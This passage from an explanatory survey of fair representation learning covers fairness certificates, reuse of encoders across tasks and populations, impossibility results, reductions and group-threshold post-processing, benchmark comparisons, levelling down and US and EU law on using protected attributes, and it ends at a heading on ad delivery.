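After a failure, FRG does not test another encoder on the same reserved people, because with repeated tests an unfair encoder would eventually pass by chance. To reduce failures, it applies a stricter version of the test during training, with the confidence limit doubled in the main experiments.

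Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian income data. The six were LAFTR, Gupta and colleagues' contrastive method, the conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, the tree encoder from *FARE*, and two methods that limit mutual information, ICVAE and LMIFR. The researchers trained each method on 20 random samples, with δ = 0.1 and several values of ε, and counted how often the gap exceeded ε on new data.

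FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and also returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. Most of the other methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when ε was small or the consumer tried to predict S. Some met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and FRG's representations tended to allow better predictions. On the health data, several methods predicted better than FRG for a similar average gap, but they often exceeded the limit when the consumer tried to predict S.

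Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%, because even with no failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. A guarantee can also hold because the representation is useless. On the Adult dataset, with ε = 3.5 points and δ = 0.01, FRG either returned no representation or produced representations from which a classifier predicted income with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.50, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

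### How close the adversary is to the best one

FRG's guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible one. Its confidence limit accounts for sampling error, which a larger sample reduces, but not for the error from using a weak adversary. FairSplit's CLIP results show how large that second error could be. On one task, the linear probe's balanced accuracy of 64% implied a gap of 29 points, but the non-linear probe proved that a gap of 90 points was possible.

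FRG avoids the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg found, because it trains its final adversary after the encoder has stopped changing. Its encoder also draws Z at random, so the theorem about one-to-one networks does not apply. The experiments support the assumption less strongly, because the adversary and the consumers were all similar neural networks. They could not show whether a different kind of model would recover more information about the protected attribute.

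The adversary's training goal is another concern. Luo and colleagues prove that the parity gap equals the absolute covariance between the adversary's guess and S, divided by the variance of S, so the best adversary maximises this covariance. In practice they train it to predict S by standard methods, but when one group is larger, a good predictor of S can understate the gap. In the earlier example with the values 1 and 2, an adversary that guessed "A" for everyone would match the best possible accuracy and show no gap, although a lender could create a gap of 57 points.

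Luo and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, and they reject another bound on mutual information because it fails if its adversary is not optimal. A producer can reduce the risk by searching many kinds of model, as AutoML does, instead of relying on a single adversary, and choosing the model with the highest balanced accuracy. If the search uses only the training data and the producer tests only the chosen model on the reserved people, the confidence limit remains valid for that model, though the search cannot prove that no better model exists.

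They also tried a version of FRG that needs no adversary. It uses Gupta and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the parity gap using mutual information, and an upper limit on that information that the producer can calculate. On Adult, guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 points required keeping group information below about 0.0044 nats. The resulting encoders kept the actual gap close to zero, far below the limit the producer had set, but predicted income relatively poorly.

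## Reusing a representation for new tasks and populations

An organisation with a single prediction task can train one fair classifier and share its decisions, so it does not need a representation. An encoder becomes worthwhile when other teams will later want to predict outcomes that nobody anticipated when the producer built it.

Most researchers nevertheless judge an encoder by its training task. Pouget and colleagues show why this cannot reveal whether its representation Z is reusable. Replacing any representation with the one-bit output of a classifier trained on it leaves accuracy and the parity gap on the training task unchanged. The one-bit version looks safer because a consumer can only copy the bit, reverse it, approve everyone or approve nobody, and none of these produces a larger gap than the classifier's own. A lender's representation that holds only "approve" or "refuse" could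 therefore do very well on such a test but be almost useless to a team trying to predict fraud.

### LAFTR on ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues tested reuse on the Heritage Health data, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They first trained an encoder using the task of predicting whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from existing illnesses, was above zero. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary neural network on other patients' encoded records for each of ten common conditions, to predict whether a patient filed an insurance claim for that condition.

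They rewarded the encoder for preserving the whole record and gave no weight to predicting the Charlson index. Without the reconstruction term, the adversary would strip out everything not needed for the training task. The table shows their results averaged over the ten conditions. The gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, so its maximum is 2.

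| Input to the new classifier | Average equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|
| Original records | 0.26 |
| Internal layer of an ordinary network | 0.24 |
| Internal layer of a network with a fairness penalty | 0.23 |
| Internal layer of a network whose adversary saw only its predictions and the outcome | 0.25 |
| LAFTR representation | 0.16 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap in seven of the ten conditions and was only slightly less accurate than the other methods. Penalising the predictions of one classifier barely helped on new tasks, which supports applying the penalty to Z itself.

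LAFTR's guarantee does not cover these results because the adversary limited the equalized-odds gap for the Charlson index, not for any of the ten conditions. For one group of metabolic conditions, the gap was still 0.44. A probe also predicted the age group from LAFTR's representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

### The TransFair benchmark

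Madras and colleagues expected the ten conditions to be related to the Charlson index to varying degrees, but did not report how closely. Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark, TransFair, that measures this. They set four criteria for its datasets:

1. The dataset is large enough to train current models and has at least one transfer task.
2. It has a standard protected attribute, and on every task a classifier trained on the original data has a parity gap of between 5 and 50 points. A smaller gap leaves little to correct, and a larger one may be impossible to close at a useful level of accuracy.
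3. At least one transfer task is roughly unrelated to the training task.
4. A classifier trained on the original data is right about 70% to 90% of the time and beats a constant prediction by more than 5 points.

TransFair measures how closely two tasks are related by the share of people who have the same label on both. It treats tasks with 50% agreement as unrelated, which is strictly correct only if at least one of them has equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Its first dataset covers 183,896 working Californians, with sex as the protected attribute. Its second contains 218,415 health records, with age over 60 as the protected attribute.

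| Task | Agreement with training task | Parity gap, original data | Accuracy, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (training task) | 100% | 6.5 points | 80.0% |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 6.6 points | 84.2% |
| Income over $30,000 | 81.0% | 5.5 points | 80.1% |
| Commuting time | 59.3% | 6.6 points | 72.7% |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 5.4 points | 82.1% |
| Charlson index above zero (training task) | 100% | 35.8 points | 75.1% |
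| Metabolic conditions | 70.3% | 39.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurological conditions | 63.3% | 24.2 points | 81.4% |
| Joint conditions | 61.9% | 17.4 points | 79.4% |
| Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 20.1 points | 78.4% |

Pouget and colleagues tested five methods: FARE, fair normalizing flows, Gupta and colleagues' contrastive method, CVIB (which limits mutual information), and sIPM-LFR (which penalises a distance between the groups' distributions). In the first round, each method used only the training task to measure usefulness. All five did reasonably well on closely related tasks such as earnings and metabolic conditions, but much worse on weeks worked and miscellaneous conditions. FARE achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and parity on each task when trained for it directly, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

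On weakly related health tasks, some of the "fair" representations led to larger parity gaps than the original data. An encoder that uses only X cannot increase the largest gap that a consumer could produce, but it can change which rule is most accurate. Suppose a marketing team wants to predict who will accept an offer. Past purchases predict this well and are spread equally across the groups, so a classifier trained on the original data has almost no gap. An encoder fitted to predict repayment might drop past purchases and keep an income code that still differs by 20 points between the groups. If only that code remains, the team's classifier could have a gap of 20 points.

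Results on the training task were also a poor guide to which method to choose. FARE seemed best on that task, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on some others, including commuting time.

Pouget and colleagues also trained three of the methods to preserve the record instead of predicting a particular task. This made FARE much better on weakly related tasks and worse on closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, but their representations remained inadequate for miscellaneous conditions. Some of these FARE versions used up to 12,800 cells, and a producer generally cannot calculate a certificate above 200 cells. A producer may therefore have to choose between a representation that is useful for many tasks and one with a proven limit on unfairness.

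### What no representation can guarantee

Better training cannot remove all of these problems. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. Any classifier that approves some people and refuses others must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, the parity gap is 1. Real populations are rarely so extreme, but a new branch or a new job opening can attract a different mix of people from each group.

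Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. The change in group sizes alone does not break marginal invariance, because parity compares rates within each group. The guarantee fails if the branch attracts different kinds of people within a group than the training data had. Separately, because the branch has so few applicants, its two approval rates will typically differ by 7 or 8 percentage points by chance if the lender approves 34% of each group on average.

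Equalized odds can fail on a new task even if the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues proved that a representation that allows perfect prediction of two different tasks can guarantee equalized odds for both only if each task has equal base rates across groups. In the invented lender's data, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. Suppose half of each group owns a home, and everyone who would repay is a homeowner. If a consumer used a perfect repayment classifier to predict home ownership, it would identify 80% of the owners in group A but only 40% in group B.

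Consumers who want accurate predictions would not do this, and a perfect classifier for ownership would satisfy equalized odds. The theorem is about a guarantee that covers every possible consumer, including one who wants to discriminate.

Another of their results affects producers that issue several representations of the same people. Each representation can be perfectly fair while the combination reveals everyone's group. Suppose each person's Z₁ is a random bit, and Z₂ equals Z₁ in group A and is the opposite in group B. Neither bit alone reveals a person's group, but comparing the two does.

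In a known population that does not change, a producer can still guarantee demographic parity for every task, and equalized odds for a task whose outcomes it had when fitting the encoder. It cannot guarantee predictive parity for all consumers unless the groups have equal base rates, because a consumer can approve everyone whatever the representation, and each group's repayment rate among approved applicants then equals its base rate.

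Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, give a more hopeful result for a fixed population. If the group is hard to predict from Z and the outcome is easy to predict from it, the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and their measures of calibration are small, even for a task the producer never considered. When base rates differ between groups, Z cannot perfectly meet both conditions.

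The guarantee weakens quickly when prediction is imperfect. For example, two groups of equal size could each have a base rate of 50%, with a one-bit Z that equals the outcome for everyone in group A but for only 60% of group B. If Z is 1 equally often in both groups, parity is perfect and Z predicts the outcome with 80% balanced accuracy, but the true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points. Shen and colleagues reply that organisations are unlikely to use inaccurate predictions, but 80% is close to the accuracy achievable on TransFair's tasks even with the original data, so the gap could be large for predictions that an organisation would use.

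### When a group's base rate changes

A population can also change while the task stays the same. Suppose an encoder gives each of the lender's applicants the value "high" or "low", and the base rate in group B then rises from 20% to 40%. The table compares an encoder that satisfied marginal invariance before the change with one that satisfied class-conditional invariance.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
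|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Marginal: "high" among repayers | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Marginal: "high" among non-repayers | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Marginal: "high" overall | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| Class-conditional: "high" among repayers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Class-conditional: "high" among non-repayers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Class-conditional: "high" overall | 38% | 24% | 38% |

With the marginal encoder, a lender that approves everyone marked "high" goes from no parity gap to one of 14 points, even though the base rates are now equal. With the class-conditional encoder, the true and false positive rates stay equal across groups, so equalized odds still holds. The parity gap happens to close here, but it would have grown from 14 to 21 points if group B's base rate had fallen to 10%.

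Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, state the assumption behind this calculation, which is that within each group the proportions of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 may change, but the distribution of features among each must stay the same. The assumption would fail if, for example, a new repayment scheme helped mainly low-income borrowers, because the people who repay would then have lower incomes than before. Under the assumption, Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy parity both before and after a change only if its decisions are unrelated to the outcome or the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out. For the changes to cancel out with the marginal encoder in the table, group A's base rate would have to rise by 23 points at the same time.

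Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them on data from which they had removed up to three quarters of one group's positive examples. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap fell from 5 to 3 points, while the parity gap grew from 1 to 32. Their procedure kept the features within each outcome unchanged, so the experiment does not show how often real populations meet that assumption.

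A producer can recheck marginal invariance as soon as new applicants arrive, but can recheck class-conditional invariance only after their outcomes are known, which may take years in lending.

When a representation is reused, the kind of change in the data matters as much as its size. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) that researchers should analyse how a dataset became biased, because fair representation methods depend on unstated assumptions about how the bias arose. They prove limits on what the methods can achieve when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. After testing the methods on medical data with distribution shifts, they doubt that the methods suit settings where predictive performance is critical.

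### One pretrained model for many tables

If an encoder can't offer any guarantee without information about the task and the population, another approach is to make it easy to adapt. FairTFM, the pretrained network that Kenfack and colleagues compared with LFR, takes this approach. It is a tabular foundation model, a type of model that adapts to a new table by taking labelled examples from that table as part of its input.

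During pretraining, the algorithm draws a synthetic table and picks a random column as the protected attribute. The network predicts the outcome for rows whose outcome and group are hidden, and a second output, the adversary, predicts the group. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the shared layers, so they learn to hide the group. Because the protected column differs from table to table, the network learns to suppress whichever attribute the examples mark as protected. A bank can mark sex as protected in its examples without knowing the sex of new applicants.

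Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 132 tasks, 120 of them from American census data. They compared it with TabPFNv2.5, a leading tabular foundation model with no fairness training. On the census tasks, FairTFM reduced the fairness gaps by 32% to 75% and accuracy by 2% to 11%, depending on how much weight pretraining gave to fairness.

The comparison with LFR used Alabama income data. Probes of a single type predicted the protected attributes (sex, race and age) with an average AUC of 0.783 from the original features and 0.542 from FairTFM's embeddings at the strongest setting. At a milder setting, the AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805.

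FairTFM removes the need to refit, but it does not produce a single Z that a producer can release for every purpose. The embedding depends on the labelled examples, so each new task needs its own. Whoever computes it needs the original records, some outcomes for the new task and the group labels of the people in the examples. A trusted producer could encode data for each consumer on request, but it would have to consider what a consumer could learn by combining several embeddings of the same people.

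## Comparing representations with training constraints and adjusted thresholds

An organisation with a single prediction task can constrain its classifier during training, or adjust the classifier's thresholds afterwards, instead of building an encoder. On tabular data, adjusted thresholds have matched or beaten the alternatives researchers tested. But they require using each applicant's group when making the decision, which the law often forbids.

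### A constraint during training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned fair training into a series of ordinary training runs. For demographic parity, their algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier whose approval rates differ by at most ε. It puts a price, λ, on the gap:

L = error rate + λ × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B − ε)

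A second price covers gaps in the other direction. For any fixed λ, minimising L is the same as ordinary training with some examples counted more heavily than others. In the invented lender's data, each mistake adds 1/1,000 to the error rate. Each approval in group A adds λ/700 to L, and each approval in group B subtracts λ/300. With λ = 0.1, an approval in group A therefore costs as much as 0.14 mistakes, while an approval in group B saves 0.33. The examples get these weights:

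| Training example | Weight |
|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.86 |
| Group A, did not repay | 1.14 |
| Group B, repaid | 1.33 |
| Group B, did not repay | 0.67 |

If λ rises above 0.3, the last weight becomes negative, and the algorithm relabels group B's non-repayers as repayers. With λ = 0.1, the best classifier that can use group membership approves people in group A whose chance of repaying is above 57% and people in group B whose chance is above 33%. Menon and Williamson derived group thresholds of this kind.

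The algorithm still has to find the right λ. One version, exponentiated gradient, trains a classifier, measures its gap, raises λ if the gap is too wide, and repeats. It returns a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, so the same applicant could get a different answer on a second attempt. A simpler version, grid search, trains one classifier for each of several values of λ and keeps the best. Both versions work with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and neither needs a new applicant's group unless the group is one of the model's features.

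Other methods add a fairness penalty to a neural network's loss. Liu and colleagues distinguish penalties that match predictions across groups, penalties that reduce the dependence between predictions and S, and penalties that align the network's internal layers, as many fair encoders do.

### Thresholds set by group

Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and adjust the finished model's output. They need only the model's scores or decisions, the recorded outcomes and the group labels for a sample of people. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a target, such as approving 80% of applicants who would repay, and finds the score threshold for each group that meets it.

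Equalized odds is harder to achieve because one threshold determines both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The lender has to find a pair of rates it can reach in both groups. If the model predicts better for one group, the lender may have to make some of that group's decisions at random.

Suppose the lender has a yes-or-no classifier that approves 10% of non-repayers in each group, but 80% of repayers in group A and only 60% in group B. The most accurate way to equalise the rates using these decisions alone is to lower group A's repayer approval rate to 60%. To do this, the lender refuses a random 26% of the people in group A whom the classifier would approve, and approves a random 3% of those it would refuse. As a result, 56 fewer repayers in group A get loans, and group B's approvals don't change. If the lender allowed a difference of 5 percentage points, it could approve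 65% of group A's repayers. With a model that produces scores, the lender would have more options, such as lowering group B's threshold.

### How to compare methods fairly

Accuracy figures from different papers are rarely comparable. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares the accuracies reported in five well-known papers, which differ by up to 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German credit. Han and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data.

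Results can also vary between runs of the same method. When Han and colleagues trained an ordinary network ten times on the German credit data, the equalized-odds gap between men and women averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. A single run could therefore make a useless method look effective, so a comparison needs repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two further errors that had made post-processing look worse than it was. Researchers often compared methods built on different base models, so a fairness method could score better because its base model predicted better. They also usually required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods a small gap. Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted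 gap, which gives a trade-off curve instead of one point.

For the first problem they propose "unprocessing", which removes a fair model's constraint by resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 15 points, while a fair model has an accuracy of 78% and a gap of 2 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 79%, its scores are probably less informative than the ordinary model's. The lender could then expect the ordinary model to be at least as accurate as the fair model after adjusting its thresholds to reduce its gap to 2 points.

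### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Cruz and Hardt tested four ordinary learning algorithms: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They tested each algorithm alone and with whichever of five fairness methods the software allowed, for a total of 20 setups.

| Fairness method | When it acts |
|---|---|
| LFR, the 2013 prototype method | Before training |
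| Correlation remover, which removes each feature's linear correlation with S | Before training |
| Reductions, exponentiated gradient | During training |
| Reductions, grid search | During training |
| FairGBM, gradient boosting with a fairness constraint | During training |

They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset. The main experiments used five American census datasets with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and compared error rates across four racial groups. A medical survey and versions limited to two groups brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

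For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one that was most accurate on validation data. They then adjusted its thresholds for every permitted equalized-odds gap, in one-percentage-point steps, and scored the results on separate test data. At every level of fairness, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

LFR could reach small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy. FairGBM and exponentiated gradient gave the best results without adjusted thresholds, although exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

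The fairness methods helped on three of the five census datasets, where the winning model's scores came from a model trained with one of them (the correlation remover twice and grid search once). They produced more accurate scores, and adjusting the thresholds then gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

Theory supports the result, since Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds gives a nearly optimal classifier under equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting comes close to the best possible scores on tabular data. They did not test images or text, where this may not hold. They also measured only equalized odds, so they did not directly rank the methods on demographic parity.

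The comparison is less complete for a data producer. The only methods it included that transform the data were LFR and a linear correction, with none of the later neural encoders. It also judged each method by one classifier's decisions, and adjusting that classifier's thresholds does not affect a different classifier that a consumer might train. *10 Years of Fair Representations* similarly describes post-processing as provably optimal when an organisation may use S when making a decision, and describes the separation between producer and consumer as the only advantage unique to representations.

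### Other benchmarks

Han and colleagues' benchmark covers only methods that act during training, including LAFTR, so its results cannot be used to test Cruz and Hardt's conclusion. It consists of 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets. On tabular data, the best balance of accuracy and fairness came from penalising the dependence between predictions and S with HSIC, the kernel measure that FairSplit also uses. This method did less well on images.

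An adversary that tried to predict S from the classifier's predictions gave erratic results, and changing the weight of its penalty had no consistent effect. LAFTR, whose adversary acts on the representation, had the steadiest fairness measures during training. Han and colleagues also found little disparity to correct in some popular datasets. In one census employment task, an ordinary network's parity gap between the sexes was only 0.6 points.

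Two years after Cruz and Hardt's study, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that post-processing was still the least used approach in the GitHub projects it examined. Of these projects, 44.8% intervened during training, 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% adjusted the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, still says that training methods typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimise accuracy and fairness together. This reasoning is plausible, but Cruz and Hardt found no such advantage in the 11 scenarios they tested.

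The newest benchmarks add little about neural encoders. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares all three approaches on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, which limits what can be learned about any individual from the data. Such data can widen the gaps between groups. Changing the data before training corrected much of both the original disparity and the added disparity. Reweighting the examples lost less accuracy than the other pre-processing methods, while LFR altered the data most aggressively. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluates eight conventional methods, but its three pre-processing methods adjust features, correlations or group labels rather than train a neural encoder.

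### What invariance does to other fairness criteria

Parikh and colleagues measured several criteria at once on five tabular datasets (Adult, a Dutch census, American crime statistics, Taiwanese credit records and COMPAS) and two diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. For the tabular data, they trained fair normalizing flows, a recent kind of encoder, with seven penalty strengths, two network sizes, two sets of features and three random seeds. With the ordinary networks they included for comparison, this came to 1,800 runs.

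Each tabular dataset had four versions. One kept the natural base rates, one equalised them, and the other two removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and test data. On Adult, removing half of the high-earning women lowered the women's base rate from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% for men.

In that 50% version of Adult, marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but it also lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.89 to 0.79 and raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Class-conditional invariance gave an AUC of 0.86, a parity gap of 0.17 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.08. The table shows results for the 50% version of every dataset, with the strongest penalty.

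| Dataset | AUC, ordinary | AUC, marginal | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Gap, marginal | Gap, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Crime statistics | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
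| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They are right that it is not sufficient if fairness means more than the criterion that each kind of invariance guarantees. On the Adult dataset, marginal invariance widened the gap in predictive parity between groups from 0.18 to 0.49.

The claim that marginal invariance is "not desirable" is harder to defend as a general claim, because it reduced the equalized-odds gap in three of the seven tasks. A penalty of about half the maximum strength lowered the gap further on the X-rays, from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for an enlarged heart, with almost no loss of AUC. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that weaker penalties can help, and that ordinary networks often contain more group information than they need for accurate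 prediction.

The increase on Adult also depends on the threshold. The study set each model's threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For Adult, this meant predicting a high income for scores above about 0.2. At the usual 0.5, marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, mainly because the classifier then predicted a high income for very few people.

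The class-conditional results are less certain than they appear in the main table. For Adult, that table gives an average equalized-odds gap of 0.08, but an appendix lists the three runs separately with gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. For COMPAS, the main table gives 0.04, but the listed runs have gaps of 0.12. The other methods' figures agree between the two tables, so the class-conditional rows may come from different settings. These discrepancies weaken the evidence that class-conditional invariance nearly closes the gap, but not the evidence that marginal invariance can widen it.

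All these measures also treat the recorded outcomes, including those in the altered test data, as correct. If a lender believes bias produced the difference in base rates, a wider equalized-odds gap on the recorded outcomes is weaker evidence of harm.

An organisation can lose accuracy by constraining the representation Z instead of its own scores. On the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues made the distribution of the ordinary network's scores the same in both groups, which reduced the parity gap to 0.006 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.81. Constraining the representation gave almost the same parity gap, 0.007, but an AUC of only 0.71. The only added benefit was protection against other consumers of the representation. For class-conditional invariance, the AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.88 for adjusted scores and 0.89 for the representation.

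### Levelling down

Any of these methods can close a gap by harming the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this often results from measuring only the difference between groups. If a cancer test detects 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, missing more cancers in the first group would close the gap but help nobody. They recommend "levelling up", which means setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. A hospital could require the test to detect at least 90% of cases in each group, and accept more false alarms in the second group if necessary.

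*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier evidence that levelling down occurs in practice. In image tasks, Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods made predictions worse for every group, most of all for the group that had started ahead. Maheshwari and colleagues studied images and text with several protected attributes, and found that performance fell for the best-off groups and did not improve for the worst-off.

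Chen and colleagues then tested eight methods on five tabular datasets with four types of model, repeating each experiment 20 times. The table shows results for the three oldest methods, averaged over the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute.

| Method | Approval rate, better-off group | Approval rate, worse-off group | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group |
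|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Adversary during training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Across all eight methods, the worse-off group's approval rate rose significantly in 64% of comparisons and fell in 3%. The better-off group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off because one group's gain accompanied the other's loss. But the changes were not always equal in size. Training with an adversary lowered the better-off group's average approval rate by 2.6 points and raised the other group's by only 0.6, which is closer to levelling down.

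The study counts every approval as a benefit, but an approval does not benefit a borrower who then defaults. The worse-off group's false positive rate rose in 61% of comparisons, although the members of that group who would repay did benefit.

To keep the better-off group's results unchanged, Chen and colleagues applied the most effective of the eight methods only to the worse-off group. Overall accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone, and the total approval rate was about one percentage point higher on average. A lender with a fixed number of loans could not do this, because each additional approval would displace someone else. The approach also requires the lender to know each applicant's group.

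### Networks that infer the group

A classifier can treat groups differently without receiving S as an input. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022) studied image networks trained to satisfy demographic parity. The more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the networks' internal layers. The networks equalized approval rates by inferring each person's group and adjusting the score accordingly.

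They demonstrated this by building the adjustment explicitly. A network's last internal layer produces a list of numbers, h, and its output is a weighted sum of them. Lohaus and colleagues trained one set of weights, w_Y, to predict the outcome and a second set, w_S, to predict the group. They then combined the two:

score = w_Y · h − λ × (w_S · h) = (w_Y − λ w_S) · h

The right-hand side is a single weighted sum, so the combined network looks exactly like an ordinary classifier. With a suitable λ, its decisions closely matched those of a network trained for parity. Conversely, subtracting the adjustment for group from a parity-trained network recovered an accurate but unequal classifier.

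Menon and Williamson's formula explains why this happens. Without access to S, the best classifier under a parity constraint relies on proxies for it. In the earlier district example, this gave thresholds of about 45% for northerners and 52% for southerners. Two applicants with the same 48% chance of repaying would get different decisions because their districts suggest different groups.

A consumer that uses only an invariant Z cannot make this adjustment, because Z does not indicate the group. The encoder makes it instead. To give both groups the same distribution of Z, the encoder may have to map similar people from different groups to different values, and Parikh and colleagues warn that this too can amount to treating them differently.

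### What the law allows

An organisation may have to choose a method based on when the method needs the group label S. All the methods need S for a sample of people, to train the model or set the thresholds, but only some also need it for each new person.

| Method | Needs a new person's group? |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, reductions and most training penalties | No |
| LEACE, KINDER and FairSplit | No |
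| Group thresholds | Yes |
| LFR, variational fair autoencoder and fair normalizing flows | Yes |

American law restricts group thresholds most strictly in hiring tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on similar grounds. Outside mortgage lending, its regulations also generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, so many lenders lack the data that group thresholds require.

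Using S only during training is less clearly unlawful. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network engages in disparate treatment if it infers race and adjusts its scores, even when the applicant's race is not an input. Kim (2022), however, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that some race-conscious steps in designing a model are not discrimination, because they only remove an existing bias. On Kim's argument, a fair encoder would be easier to defend as a correction for biased data than as a way to reach a chosen approval rate.

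Federal agencies retreated from claims of disparate impact, the legal term for neutral practices with unequal effects, after an executive order of April 2025 told them to give such enforcement low priority. A company therefore has less reason to fear federal action over a parity gap. But the order did not repeal the statutes, and employees can still sue over disparate impact under the 1991 Act. A 2015 Supreme Court decision allows similar claims in housing. The rules against treating groups differently also still apply. Retraining a model and choosing the version with the smallest gap carries less legal risk than setting a separate threshold for each group, because the company uses S only to measure the result.

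European law also limits decisions based on S. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Separately, data protection law normally prohibits processing data about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, even to check for bias. Sex and age are not on that list, so a producer can use them more easily.

As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to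 other AI systems and postponing the high-risk rules, so what a provider may do depends on which version of the Act applies to its system.

These conditions suit a producer that uses S to fit an encoder and releases only Z. They suit group thresholds less well, because the organisation would have to keep processing S for each new applicant. But the producer must have removed the group information from Z. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can count as sensitive data, so if a probe can recover ethnicity from Z, the producer may be sharing data that the AI Act requires it to keep from others.

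## Whether the methods carry over to advertising

Dwork and colleagues' original example came from advertising, with a credit card company choosing what each segment of website visitors saw. An advertiser on a platform such as Facebook has less control. It sets a budget and describes an eligible audience, but the platform picks which eligible users see the ad. This second step, which researchers call ad delivery, can keep a job or housing ad away from one group even if the advertiser excluded nobody.

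### How an auction picks the audience

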